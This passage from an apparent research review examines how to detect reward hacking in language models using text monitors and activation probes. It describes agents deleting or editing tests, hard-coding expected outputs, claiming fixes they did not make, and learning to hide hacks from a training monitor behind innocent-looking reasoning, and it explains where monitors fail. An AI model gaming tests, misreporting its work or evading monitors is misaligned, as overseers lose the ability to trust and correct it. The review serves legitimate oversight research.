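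Researchers can use a testbed to check which case applies by stopping the model from writing out its reasoning and counting how often it still hacks. If the rate barely changes, the model does not need written reasoning to hack, though it may still have a plan in its activations.

### Changing what the model is told about the grader

Smith and colleagues suggest testing whether the dog's whining is tactical by watching how it responds to an owner who is clearly sceptical. If it keeps whining, it has probably learned a response and is not trying to change the owner's mind. *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* (Angelou and Smith, 2025) applies the same principle to models. A strategically deceptive model would behave differently if the relevant facts were different, so a model trained always to say that the sky is green is not deceptive.

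Researchers could run two experiments on the coding agent. In the first, they would tell it that the grader restores deleted tests before running them, so deletion earns nothing. An agent that deletes tests as part of a plan to pass should stop or look for another shortcut, while one acting from habit should carry on. In the second, they would tell it that nobody will read its reasoning. If it starts to mention the deletions again, it was probably leaving them out because of the reader. In the mixed case, the agent would change its behavior in the first experiment but still not mention the deletions in the second.

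Swapping an applicant's nationality in the loan experiment shows that the model uses nationality, but it doesn't show whether the model takes the monitor into account when it writes the summary.

Such tests can mislead. The agent may not believe what it is told, so unchanged behaviour doesn't prove that it is acting out of habit. It may also have learned to react to words like "grader" or "monitor", and then it could change its behaviour without any planning. Researchers can reduce this second risk by varying the wording or by letting the agent discover the facts itself, for instance from a log showing that a deleted test was restored.

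A prompt can also change what a model believes or start a role-play. Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and found it very difficult to get it to drop the identity. They think the prompt changed what Gemini believed. But on MASK, the honesty benchmark, telling the model to stop role-playing almost always made it return to its own identity. A statement about the grader could have either effect on the agent.

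As with leaked answers, even a successful test doesn't show what caused any particular deletion. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* points out that a model's output is partly random, so its answer can change between two conditions by chance. Two runs with identical reasoning could therefore receive opposite labels. Fixing the random seed doesn't help, because a slightly different prompt can change the rest of the text.

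This makes it hard to label examples for an intent probe, though less so if the effect is very large. If deletions fell from 40% to 1% when the agent was told that they earned nothing, at least 97.5% of the original deletions would have depended on what it had been told. Researchers could then label nearly all of the original deletions as sensitive to the grader, though that would not make them attempts to deceive.

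### Whether anyone can label intent

Smith and colleagues considered avoiding these difficulties by building a deceptive model on purpose, but became less optimistic about the idea. Fine-tuning mainly shapes what a model does, so training it to lie more often may only produce conditioned deception. Researchers can also try to implant a belief by training on documents that describe a world in which some claim is true, and then study a model that lies about it. But this sometimes fails, especially with implausible claims, and checking whether it worked requires the same methods as checking any other belief. Training the model to hide the belief makes the check even harder. A partial solution is to choose beliefs that affect the model's behaviour in other ways.

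The same objection applies to a model trained against a monitor. The model's training record shows which outputs earned reward, but not what it believed or wanted when producing them.

Smith and colleagues attribute beliefs using a practical criterion from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A system has a belief to the extent that treating it as having that belief predicts its behaviour. Beliefs, desires and actions constrain one another, so an observer who knows two of them can often infer the third. Researchers can usually assume that an animal wants food or safety, but a language model's beliefs and desires are both uncertain, and its beliefs also shift with the context.

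A model trained on reward may not want reward. Smith and colleagues consider the similar idea that models want to reduce their training loss, but doubt that it describes the models' psychology. They observe that every animal's behaviour could be described as maximising its genetic fitness, but we don't expect animals to think about fitness.

Agents provide better evidence than chatbots because they act as well as talk. If an agent deletes a test and then claims to have fixed the bug, an observer can compare the claim with the action. Smith and colleagues are therefore optimistic about studying reward hacking in complex environments. However, they think that two behaviours central to these testbeds, modifying tests so that they pass and obscuring reasoning when training rewards depend on it, are probably reflexive. A detector that works on these behaviours would be useful, but it might reveal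 little about strategic deception. Smith and colleagues don't rule out that it would generalise to strategic deception, but they argue that nobody can currently test whether it does.

Angelou and Smith add that an intention may not correspond to any single quantity inside the model, a difficulty that would remain even with perfect labels. A chess program that searches through possible moves can choose one move over another without storing a preference for it anywhere, because the preference emerges from the search as a whole. If deceptive intent is like this, an intent probe could fail to detect it in a model that is withholding a plan.

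A researcher replying to the announcement of Smith and colleagues' paper accepts the difficulties but is still optimistic. The researcher has found work on lie detection slow for the same reasons, and admits that one of their own papers initially got the definition wrong. But the researcher argues that for many factual statements, it is possible to measure whether a model believes them, and that a detector of statements the model believes to be false would be valuable even if nobody could label deception.

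### Leaving intent aside

Hollinsworth and colleagues take this approach. They aim to detect knowing falsehoods, which are statements that the model believes to be false, whether or not it intends to mislead anyone. They accept three kinds of evidence for a belief:

- The preceding text clearly establishes the fact, for example in the output of a tool.
- The model gives the true answer once the researchers remove a pressure to lie.
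- The model could not have done well in training without absorbing the fact.

This removes the need to label intent, but researchers still have to establish what the model believes. Smith and colleagues point out that role-play and changing beliefs make this difficult too. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) supports them, finding that probes for truth, deception and lies often fail when a model plays a persona with false beliefs, and that they respond to concepts that merely accompany lying. The first kind of evidence is the safest for a coding agent, since the log records what happened to the test.

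However, a model that silently deletes a test makes no statement to assess, and a cover story in its reasoning doesn't count because Hollinsworth and colleagues' definition covers only what the model tells the user. In their agent experiments, they solve this by adding a question after each action, such as whether the agent did anything the user did not ask for. They supply the answers "Yes" and "No" themselves and compare the probe's scores for the two. If the agent has deleted a test without permission, "No" is false whether it had a plan, a cover story or only a habit. The method could therefore detect the deletion in all three cases, but it could not distinguish between them.

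The simplest option is to train a hack probe on whether the agent deleted the test. The labels don't depend on what the model believes, so researchers can use the probe on a model trained against a monitor without first deciding why its reasoning doesn't mention the hack. But they can't then claim to have detected deceptive intent. This matters because a model with a plan may adapt when its overseers change their methods, while one acting out of habit may continue as before.

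## Is the misbehaviour hidden from every reader of text, or only from the monitor used in training?

The flagged share f applies to only one monitor. If training lowers f from 0.9 to 0.05, a different reader of the same reasoning might still catch many of the hacks, and a reader of the files might not need the reasoning at all. To learn whether activations reveal misbehaviour that text does not, researchers therefore have to compare a probe with the best readers of text they can find.

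### Why a monitor misses a hack

*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the possible reasons why a reasoning monitor fails. The paper starts with an ideal reader, who knows how likely the model is to produce each output after a given chain of thought and judges every output correctly. Even this reader gains nothing from reasoning that carries no information about the misbehaviour beyond what is in the prompt.

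A practical monitor can do worse than the ideal reader in two ways. It can misjudge what the model will do after writing such reasoning, which Anwar and colleagues call the information gap (G). It can also misjudge whether the resulting output counts as misbehaviour, which they call elicitation error (E). The monitor's accuracy falls short of the ideal reader's by at most

√(2(G + E)),

where G and E are average divergences between the monitor's probabilities and the correct ones.

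The monitor might miss a test deletion for any of three reasons. The agent might write the same reasoning whether it is about to repair the code or delete the test. It might use a harmless phrase mostly before deletions, which a reader familiar with this agent would learn to recognise. Or it might give the excuse that the test is obsolete, and the monitor might not flag it. Only the first would hide the deletion from every reader of the reasoning.

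Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to dominate in current models, which have little ability to encode hidden messages in their reasoning. If they are right, a better reader could detect many of the hacks that a training monitor misses.

They also treat misbehaviour as a property of the prompt and the output, so a competent reader of the output could find it even if the reasoning looks clean. In one of their experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model worked on hard maths problems under a faulty grader that accepted any negative number. A monitor checked the reasoning during training, and the model learned to write genuine-looking reasoning followed by an answer that exploited the fault. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* gives an example from a model trained with the same loophole but no monitor, in which the reasoning concludes that n = 22 but the final answer is −22, a mismatch visible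 to anyone who compares the two.

One of Yan and Hewitt's tasks shows that reading the output is not always enough to detect misbehaviour. The model acts as a judge, scoring pairs of responses that people had rated equally good, and it learns to favour the response written by a Gemini model. A single lopsided score looks like an ordinary opinion, so a reader can detect the bias only by looking across many comparisons and knowing which model wrote each response.

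A reader of text can therefore benefit from seeing several runs together. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) tests this kind of detection on 517 coding transcripts. A prompted model receives a cluster of whole transcripts, picks out those that contain reward hacking, and describes the hack in its own words.

### A large comparison on coding agents

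In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran several readers of text and several activation-based detectors on the same runs. They collected 173,561 runs in which Qwen3-8B, a small open model, tried to solve competitive programming problems. The model had up to three turns and received test results between them. In one environment, it could edit the tests as well as its solution. In the other, the tests were read-only, so any shortcut had to be in the solution, such as printing the expected outputs or treating the visible inputs as special cases.

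GPT-5.4 labelled 136,900 runs by examining the final code and tests, the changes to the tests, and the results of running the code, including on 12 hidden cases per problem. A rule marked the rest as honest because they had failed the visible tests and left the test file unchanged. A human annotator who had not seen the labels agreed with them on 97% of a sample of 305 runs.

Jiang and colleagues record an attempt whenever the final files show a shortcut, and a success only if the run also passes the visible tests and fails the hidden ones. If the agent deletes one failing test but another visible test still fails, the run counts as an attempt but not a success.

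The choice of label has a large effect on what a detector learns. The training runs with editable tests contained 11,003 tampering attempts but only 294 successes, so a label based on success marks 97% of the attempts as negative examples. A detector built on simple features of the code scored an AUC of 0.99 at recognising attempts when its training labels marked attempts, but only 0.25 when they marked successes. In the second case it usually ranked tampering below honest work, even when it was trained only on runs with editable tests. The main activation detector scored 0.98 with attempt labels and 0.65 with success labels.

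Measuring AUC within each problem prevents a detector from scoring well just by recognising problems where the agent often takes shortcuts. Suppose the agent takes a shortcut in 80 of 100 runs on a hard problem and in 20 of 100 runs on an easy one. A detector that gives every run on the hard problem the same high score and every run on the easy problem the same low score has an AUC of 0.80 across all 200 runs, even though it can't distinguish shortcuts from honest work on either problem.

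Jiang and colleagues therefore calculate the AUC separately for each problem and average the results, which would give this detector 0.5. Their test set had 315 problems that did not appear in training, and 239 of them had both honest runs and shortcuts.

### How the detectors scored

The table gives the average AUC within each problem and the share of shortcuts each detector caught at a false-positive rate of 1%.

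| Detector | AUC, all problems | AUC, editable tests | AUC, read-only tests | Caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 0.953 | 0.946 | 0.967 | 83% |
| Code features | 0.985 | 0.991 | 0.973 | 75% |
| Prompted Qwen3-8B | 0.785 | 0.672 | 0.995 | 68% |
| Activations | 0.987 | 0.981 | 0.997 | 92% |
| Activations and code features | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.999 | 99% |

The word-frequency detector uses single words and pairs of words in the final files. The code features are 22 measurements, such as how many test cases disappeared and how many of the expected outputs appear literally in the solution. The prompted monitor is the same model as the agent, given the problem, the original tests and the final files, and prompted to classify whether the submission takes a shortcut. The activation detector scores each token of the agent's final turn with a linear probe on two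 layers and averages the eight highest scores. The last row combines the code features with this detector and two other activation detectors.

Activations alone and code features alone performed about equally well by AUC, with a difference of 0.002 that is well within the margin of error. Code features did slightly better when the agent could edit the tests, and activations when it could not. Combining the two helped most at the strict false-positive rate, where the combination caught 99% of the shortcuts, compared with 83% for the best text-only detector in the table. That gain is substantial, but the text-only detectors were weak.

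The prompted monitor was weak on editable tests. Almost all the shortcuts there changed the test file, and checking whether the file had changed gives an AUC of 0.92. The monitor had both versions of the file but scored only 0.67. This is a clear case of elicitation error, because the evidence was in the text and the monitor did not use it.

For a second agent, Llama-3.1-8B, the best detector used only text. Nearly all of this agent's shortcuts were edits to the tests. A detector using code features scored 0.995, while the best detector that read activations as the agent wrote scored 0.939. Adding activations to the code features lowered the score to 0.987.

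### What the labels and prompts leave out

GPT-5.4 identified all of these shortcuts from the files and the test results. Misbehaviour that left no trace in the files would have counted as honest, so the data can't contain a confirmed shortcut that is hidden from every reader of text.

A second strong model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, followed the same labelling procedure on 107,035 runs from earlier collections and agreed with GPT-5.4 on 96% of them. But the labelling procedure also uses the results of the hidden tests, which the detectors did not have, so the agreement doesn't show how well a strong model would detect shortcuts from the transcript alone.

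The prompts also made the shortcuts easier to see. They told the agent to make the tests pass "by any means necessary", and the read-only version added that printing the expected outputs counted as success. An agent with this permission gains nothing by hiding a shortcut. In the read-only test runs, 93% of the cheating solutions named the shortcut in a comment.

When Jiang and colleagues removed the permission from the read-only prompt, the rate of shortcuts fell from 22% to 0.9%. Removing it made little difference when the tests were editable. The agent took shortcuts in 16.3% of those runs with the permission and 19.5% without it. So the permission explains most of the hard-coded answers but not the edits to the tests. With its threshold unchanged, the activation detector still caught 73% of the 37 read-only shortcuts in the new runs and 82% of the 593 shortcuts with editable tests, though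 it also flagged 3% of the honest runs with editable tests.

Another of their detectors shows how much information the finished files contain. They had Qwen3-8B read the original problem and the finished files, and trained probes on the activations from this reading instead of the activations from writing the code. The AUC was 0.998. This detector uses activations, but its only input was text that a text-only detector could also have read.

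A model's weights and the text so far determine its activations. If every run comes from one model, as here, then in principle no misbehaviour that a probe detects is hidden from every reader of text, because someone with a copy of the weights can calculate from the full transcript anything the probe detects. The practical question is whether anyone can build a text-only detector that finds the same misbehaviour without using those weights. This argument doesn't apply to the earlier case of a lying model and an honest one that produce identical text, because the two models have different weights.

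### Training against one text detector

Jiang and colleagues also used their detectors as penalties while training Qwen3-8B on problems with read-only tests. Without a penalty, the agent cheated in 82–91% of the solutions that passed the visible tests.

When the word-frequency detector supplied the penalty, cheating was rare at first but later returned to 46% of the passing solutions in training. The detector's AUC on these solutions fell from 0.96 to 0.14, so it usually scored shortcuts lower than honest work. It missed 339 of the 344 shortcuts from later in training. An activation detector not used in this training flagged 96% of the shortcuts.

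A reader of text failed and a probe succeeded, which looks like the result a testbed of this kind should produce. But the researchers' code-feature detectors also caught most of the same 344 shortcuts.

| Detector | AUC on the later solutions | Shortcuts flagged | Honest solutions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven features of the solution | 0.96 | 89% | 17% |
| All 22 code features | 0.91 | 78% | 9% |

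The seven features mainly measure whether the visible test inputs and outputs appear literally in the solution. Most of the shortcuts no longer had comments that gave them away, but many solutions still contained the outputs they were supposed to calculate. Of the 339 shortcuts the word-frequency detector missed, the seven features flagged 89% and missed about 37. Even those 37 were not hidden from every reader, because GPT-5.4 had labelled them as shortcuts after reading the problem, the visible tests, the code and its output on six hidden cases.

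The 96% result therefore shows that the activation detector kept working after one text detector had failed. Activations may not have been necessary to find the shortcuts, but they may still be better than code features, which wrongly flagged many honest solutions. All of these percentages are imprecise because most of the shortcuts came from a few training runs.

The code features also worked as a penalty. When all 22 were used, the agent had not learned to evade them after 240 training steps. Over the last 120 of those steps, it cheated in 1.2% of the solutions that passed the visible tests on new problems, and the detector's AUC on the training solutions was 0.98. With the activation detector as the penalty, the agent cheated in 0.5% of such solutions, but 24.5% of its attempts ended in an honest pass, compared with 33.3% with the code features. The seven features alone were less reliable.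 Over the first 120 steps, the agent cheated in 10.5% of its passing solutions (95% interval 2% to 25%).

One text detector failed under training pressure, while another kept working for as long as the researchers tested it. The word-frequency detector probably failed because it relied on comments, which a shortcut doesn't need. But a solution that prints the expected outputs must contain them in some form, and a tampered test file must differ from the original.

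By the same logic, when a model trains against a chain-of-thought monitor, a reader of the log should lose less accuracy than a reader of the chain of thought. This is only an analogy, because the text detectors in these experiments read the final files and the penalties did not target the agent's reasoning. Training also lasted at most 360 steps, and longer training might defeat the code features too.

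### Measuring how early the reward is within reach

A text-only detector can also use a model's reasoning without relying on what that reasoning describes. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, a paper from the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, proposes such a method, called TRACE, based on the idea that a shortcut is usually easier than the task. A model that takes a shortcut can therefore often get the reward after very little of its reasoning, even if it goes on to write a long and convincing solution.

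TRACE cuts off the model's reasoning at several points, forces the model to answer at each, and measures the average reward of those answers. It then plots the reward against the share of the reasoning used and scores each response by the area under the curve. This score is separate from the AUC that measures a detector's accuracy.

Suppose the researchers cut the reasoning at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. A model that uses a leaked answer might earn average rewards of 0.6, 1, 1, 1 and 1, while an honest model might earn 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. If the points are joined with straight lines, the areas under the lines are 0.95 and 0.25. TRACE flags a response if its area is larger than the average for the same model before training.

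The researchers trained models on maths and coding tasks with deliberate loopholes. In maths, either the prompt contained the correct answer disguised as a problem number, or the grader accepted any negative number. In coding, either the prompt included a solution that the model was told not to use, or the grader accepted any program containing the word "else".

To label the hacks, they either checked whether the model failed when the leaked answer was replaced with a wrong one, or regraded the response without the loophole. They compared detectors by F1 score, which is high only if a detector catches most hacks and most of its alarms are correct. TRACE outperformed a 72-billion-parameter reasoning monitor by more than 65% in maths and a 32-billion-parameter one by more than 30% in coding.

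They also tested whether TRACE could tell a single model's hacks from its honest responses, which is closer to what a testbed needs. In maths, TRACE had an F1 score of nearly 1.0, compared with about 0.7 for the monitor. In coding, TRACE scored 0.6 and the monitor scored below 0.1.

One response shows why the monitor struggled. The model first calculated a wrong answer, then appeared to correct itself and arrived at the leaked one. The full text reads like careful checking, but when the researchers cut the response off early, the model already gave the leaked answer.

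TRACE has several limitations as a baseline for these testbeds:

- **Access.** It needs to run the model repeatedly from partly written reasoning and to calculate the reward each time. A saved transcript is not enough.
- **Tasks that need little reasoning.** If a bug is trivial, an honest agent will also pass the tests after an early interruption, so its area will be large too. One small model in the coding experiments learned to skip its reasoning altogether, and neither TRACE nor the monitor could then assess it.
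- **The starting model.** If the model already takes shortcuts before training, the threshold will be too high. Training can also make a model write more than it needs on easy problems, which increases the area without any hacking.
- **Training pressure.** The researchers did not use a monitor or TRACE itself as a penalty. They expect that a model trained against TRACE would learn hacks that only work after the full reasoning.

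Training against an ordinary reasoning monitor changes what the model writes, but it doesn't obviously change how early in its reasoning the model could get the reward. TRACE might therefore still work on such a model, but this needs testing. It also hasn't been shown to work on agents that take many actions, where interrupting the reasoning early can change everything that follows.

### The text-only detectors a fair test needs

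A probe's lead over the training monitor has several possible explanations, and each of the following detectors tests one of them.

| Text-only detector | What it uses | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Reader of actions | Commands, changes to files and the final answer | The misbehaviour was visible outside the reasoning |
| Trained text classifier | The whole transcript and the probe's training labels | The probe did better because it had labelled examples |
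| Stronger prompted model | The whole transcript, and several runs together where possible | The training monitor was too weak to recognise the misbehaviour |
| TRACE | Shortened reasoning and the reward for early answers | The reward was available too early for an honest solution |

Both simple programs and a language model should check the trained model's actions. A program can reliably detect a deleted file, but a language model may be better at recognising a change that technically follows the instructions but defeats their purpose.

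A trained text classifier is an easy baseline to overlook when evaluating a probe. Researchers train a probe on hundreds or thousands of labelled runs, while a prompted monitor usually has only a description of what to look for, so if the probe does better, the reason may be the labels and not the activations. Jiang and colleagues included a trained classifier based on CodeBERT, a small language model for code, and it reached an AUC of 0.969 even though it could read only 512 tokens. A fairer comparison would use a classifier that can read the entire transcript and is built on a model at least as capable as the agent.

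Larger prompted monitors do better, but size may not be enough. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* found that monitors improved between 7 and 72 billion parameters, but only a little of that gain came after 14 billion. Hacks by more capable models were also harder to detect. The 72-billion-parameter monitor did better when the monitored model had to calculate something to use the leaked answer, because the calculation then appeared in the reasoning. These monitors were from the Qwen2.5 family, released in 2024, so we can't infer from their failures what current models would miss.

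Researchers could also prompt the trained model to review its own transcripts. Anwar and colleagues show that using the model to predict its own outputs removes the information gap, since its predictions match its behaviour by construction. Elicitation error would remain, because the model might still judge that deleting a test is acceptable.

Text monitors won't always match a probe, and on some tasks even monitors that researchers have tuned for the task fail. A comparison can only show this if all the detectors are tested on the same runs and none of them supplies the labels. A program can label the runs by checking whether the test file still exists, so the strongest available language model can be used as a text monitor and compared with the probe.

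## Do activation probes still detect the misbehaviour, and what are they reading?

A probe that catches hacks the reasoning no longer mentions may be responding to the hacks themselves, or it could score just as well by responding to any other difference between the hacking and honest runs, such as their length or which model produced them. Training against a monitor can create such differences, so researchers have to rule them out before crediting a probe with detecting misbehaviour.

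### The direct test

The most direct evidence comes from *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026. After its open models had learned to hack behind benign-looking reasoning, the researchers applied linear probes at the reasoning tokens to the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer of the model adds to. The probes still had high recall, meaning they flagged most of the hacks.

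The probes are applied during the reasoning, before the model writes its answer. This is a strength of the design, because the probes cannot be responding to the finished hack. They can still respond to the prompt and to the reasoning so far, since activations at any token depend on all the text before it.

The paper's abstract does not describe the controls needed to judge how much the result shows, and it gives no figures for recall or the false-positive rate. Recall means little without the false-positive rate, the share of honest runs flagged, because a probe that flagged every run would have 100% recall. On Largest Island, only hacking earns the reward, so every honest run is also a failure.

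The abstract also doesn't specify which runs the researchers used to train the probes. If they trained the probes on the original model, which still described its hacks in its reasoning, and applied them unchanged to the later model, high recall would show that a signal had survived training against the monitor. If they instead trained the probes on the later model's hacks, the probes could have learned whatever distinguishes those particular runs. The abstract doesn't mention a text classifier trained on the same labels either. Without that comparison, the results show only that the probes outperform a monitor the model had already learned to evade.

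Hacking also decouples the activations during the reasoning from those during the answer. This may be because the model keeps its plan out of its reasoning. A simpler explanation is that activations depend on the text, and reasoning about an ordinary solution differs from code that takes a shortcut. Researchers could test this with honest runs in which the model reasons about one approach and then submits another. If the activations decouple there too, the effect reflects the mismatch in the text.

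### Recognising the model instead of the hack

In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao trained a probe in a way that makes one alternative explanation hard to rule out. They gave each of three open models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, a set of adapters, which are small groups of extra weights trained on top of an unchanged model. They trained the control adapter on ordinary instruction-following data and the hack adapter on School of Reward Hacks, a dataset of reward hacking on mostly harmless tasks.

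The researchers recorded activations from the last four layers while both adapters answered the same prompts. For each layer, they used a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents activations as features, only a few of which are active at once. They compressed these features and fitted a linear classifier to them. The monitor's score for a response is the classifiers' average probability across all tokens and the four layers, and the monitor raises an alarm when the score reaches 0.5.

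The classifiers' labels recorded which adapter had produced the activations. They did not record whether the particular response was a hack.

To test the monitor, the researchers trained four more adapters on mixtures of hacking and ordinary data, which the monitor had not seen. They compared its flags with GPT-4o's judgments of the finished answers. The table gives the F1 scores for answers produced without written reasoning.

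| Hacking data in the adapter's training | Falcon | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (control) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 5% | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.897 |
| 10% | 0.868 | 0.837 | 0.862 |
| 50% | 0.903 | 0.946 | 0.868 |
| 90% | 0.868 | 0.941 | 0.862 |
| 100% (hack) | 0.903 | 0.961 | 0.784 |

These scores look strong, but a monitor that merely recognised the adapter could achieve many of them. Suppose GPT-4o considers a share q of an adapter's responses to be hacks, and the monitor flags every response from that adapter. It catches all the hacks, and a share q of its alarms are correct, so its F1 score is

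2q / (1 + q).

If q were 82%, the score would be 0.90, the same as the monitor's score on Falcon's hack adapter. Llama's score of 0.96 would require a q of about 92%. On the control adapter, such a monitor would only have to avoid flagging anything.

The average score also rose with the share of hacking data in an adapter's training, fairly steadily for Falcon and Llama and less steadily for Qwen. Wilhelm and colleagues call this a signal of "reward-hacking exposure". That description is apt, but exposure describes an adapter's training, and a heavily exposed adapter can still give an honest answer. The signal often appeared early in the reasoning and persisted, which they take as evidence of a broad shift in the model's policy. A probe that detected which adapter was in use would show the same persistence, although this wouldn't obviously explain why the score fell during Llama's reasoning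 and rose during Qwen's.

A fine-tuned model can be very easy to recognise. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared the activations of 33 fine-tuned models with those of their original versions on the first five tokens of random web text. The average difference revealed the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the text was unrelated to it. Adding this difference to the activations of a model that had learned false facts about baking made it write about baking cakes in response to an unrelated request. An agent with access to these differences identified specific details of the training over 30 times better than agents that could only prompt the models.

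Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning mostly removed the traces. None of the 33 models was trained against a monitor, so the result doesn't show how strong the traces would be in a testbed. But there is good reason to look for them in a testbed trained on only one or two narrow environments.

Pooling runs from different models can make a useless probe look good. Suppose a trained model hacks in 80 of 100 runs and the original model in 10 of 100. A probe that fires whenever the trained model is running catches 80 of the 90 runs with hacks and flags 20 of the 110 without. Its AUC is 0.85 on the pooled runs but 0.5 within either model's runs.

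Researchers can avoid this by taking both the hacks and the honest runs from a single checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved at one point in training. They can also run the trained model on tasks that offer no shortcut, where a hack probe should not flag anything. The same concern applies to the earlier experiment in which Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe distinguished a lying model from a truthful one on identical transcripts. Only the weights differed, so the probe could simply have recognised which model it was reading. To rule that out, it would need to be trained on data from other models.

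### When every success is a hack

Even within one checkpoint, hacking may coincide with success. On Largest Island, a probe that predicts whether the model will earn the reward also perfectly predicts hacking. While the model is still reasoning, before its answer is graded, its activations may already carry information about how likely the attempt is to succeed.

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) use labels that separate hacking from success. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems in which the submitted code could replace the function that runs the tests. They checked whether each submission replaced the function, and whether it passed the real tests as well as its own. These checks give five categories, on which a probe for hacking should behave differently from a probe for success.

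| Category | What the submission does | Hack probe | Success probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hack | Replaces the tests and passes only its own | Fires | Fires |
| Failed hack | Replaces the tests but fails its own | Fires | Silent |
| Correct, with a hack | Replaces the tests but also passes the real ones | Fires | Fires |
| Correct | Passes the real tests without replacing them | Silent | Fires |
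| Incorrect | Fails the real tests without replacing them | Silent | Silent |

If a dataset contains only successful reward hacks and incorrect submissions, a probe that perfectly detects hacking and one that perfectly detects success both have an AUC of 1. If the dataset also includes failed hacks and correct submissions, with equal numbers of all four, the success probe's AUC falls to 0.5 while the hack probe's stays at 1. A testbed built on tasks with no honest solution therefore needs failed hacks from the same tasks and honest successes from comparable tasks. If the honest successes came only from easy problems, a probe could score well by recognising difficulty.

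### Sensitivity to length

Hacks may also differ in length from honest solutions, in which case a probe that responds to length would appear to detect hacking. Training can change the length of both. In some of Yan and Hewitt's runs, the model's reasoning shrank to a few words.

Wong and colleagues encountered this problem in early experiments with simple linear probes, which used either the average activation across a response or only the activation at its last token. Both kinds of probe were highly sensitive to response length, and the model easily evaded them as its responses grew longer during training.

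Averaging makes a response's score depend on its length, even if the probe scores individual tokens accurately. Suppose 20 tokens reveal a hack and score 0.9, while the rest score 0.1. The average is 0.26 in a response of 100 tokens but only 0.12 in a response of 800, although the activations contain the same evidence of the hack. The monitor by Wilhelm and colleagues averages over the whole reasoning or the whole answer, so its scores could change with length in this way.

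Using the highest token score instead of the average avoids the dilution but makes false alarms more likely in longer responses. If each honest token has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a false alarm, a 100-token response has a 1% chance of at least one, and an 800-token response has an almost 8% chance. Wong and colleagues settled on a probe that learns how much weight to give each token when producing a single score. They report that this probe is robust to length and still sensitive to a signal confined to a few tokens.

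The simplest check is to calculate the AUC of length alone on the same runs. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) did this for detectors of rule violations in text in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*. Length scored 0.566, barely better than guessing, so it could not account for their probe's 0.952 on the same kind of data. If length scores much higher, researchers can compare each hack with honest runs of similar length.

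### Wording that the monitor ignores

Training against a monitor discourages the wording that the monitor flags. Other wording may still distinguish hacks from honest work, and a probe can learn to use it.

*A False Average* (2026) demonstrates this with hacks whose reasoning gave an innocent account of the agent's actions. A separate open model, Qwen3-8B, read the transcripts, and the researchers trained a linear probe on its activations. The probe separated the hacks from legitimate solutions with an AUC of 0.94, although Qwen3-8B's own verdicts scored only 0.57. When Qwen3-8B saw only the actions, the probe's AUC dropped to 0.78, close to the 0.73 of a monitor that reads actions. Most of the probe's advantage over that monitor therefore came from the innocent-looking reasoning.

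The monitor may have detected the hacks but did not flag them because of the innocent account. To test this, the researchers inserted a command that deleted the test directory. The monitor caught it every time, whichever account accompanied it. It also caught 20 of the 21 innocently described hacks that touched the grading code, and gave low suspicion scores to the four that didn't. So an innocent account did not stop the monitor from detecting an obvious violation. The test cannot show what happens when the actions contain no obvious sign of one. The probe had its advantage in those cases, and the researchers do not explain why.

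This probe never used the activations of the model that misbehaved, so it was in effect a text-only detector. A probe on the misbehaving model's own reasoning tokens might pick up the same cues in the text, in which case its score would be little evidence of what the model represents beyond that text. The same could be true of the activation detector in Jiang and colleagues' experiment, which still flagged 96% of shortcuts after a text detector had failed.

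In other settings, probes have depended heavily on particular words. *The Illusion of Intent* tested linear probes for malicious intent in several language models. Their AUC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 when the researchers removed the most predictive words. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, whereas these probes ranked malicious prompts below benign ones almost every time. The edited prompts may still have differed systematically from the benign ones, but the probes could no longer identify them correctly.

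A probe can also respond to format instead of the property it is meant to detect. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* examined probes that supposedly detect whether a model represents its situation as a test. The probes responded overwhelmingly to the structured layout typical of benchmarks and failed to generalise to free-form prompts. A hacking testbed could have a similar confound if its impossible tasks were laid out differently from its honest ones.

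Sadhu and colleagues tested whether detectors use the rule that makes an action wrong. In one example, a rule requires a company to delete personal data within 90 days, and the company keeps it for 400. A deployed detector flags the violation, but it also flags the same case after the researchers remove the rule or replace it with an unrelated one. Removing, shuffling or replacing the rules left accuracy unchanged for every guard model and activation probe they tested. One guard model correctly cited the position of the relevant clause in 91–95% of cases, but its verdict barely changed when the researchers replaced that clause with a permissive one.

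They also compared their probe with a classifier based only on word frequencies. Across 11 datasets, each held out in turn, both had an average AUC of 0.728, but their scores differed widely on some datasets. On the compliance cases, with the field that stated the outcome removed, the probe scored 0.783 and the word classifier 0.523. On a set of legal questions, the probe scored 0.549 and the word classifier 0.865. So a probe can detect something that word frequencies miss, but an average over several datasets won't show where. Most of these experiments used a model with only 1 billion parameters, and larger models might represent the rules better.

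A comparable experiment for the coding agent would vary both the user's instructions and the agent's action. The user would allow the agent to delete obsolete tests in half the tasks and forbid it in the other half, and the agent would delete a test in half the runs in each group. A probe that responds only to deletions would fire on half of all runs, and half of those runs would involve permitted deletions. If only forbidden deletions count as misbehaviour, the probe would have a recall of 100% and a false-positive rate of 33%. Researchers could then see that it detects deletions, which may be useful, rather than rule-breaking.

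### Why a probe can miss hacks that the activations still reveal

A low score is just as ambiguous, because the activations may contain no sign of the hack, or the probe may be a poor match for the model, task or threshold.

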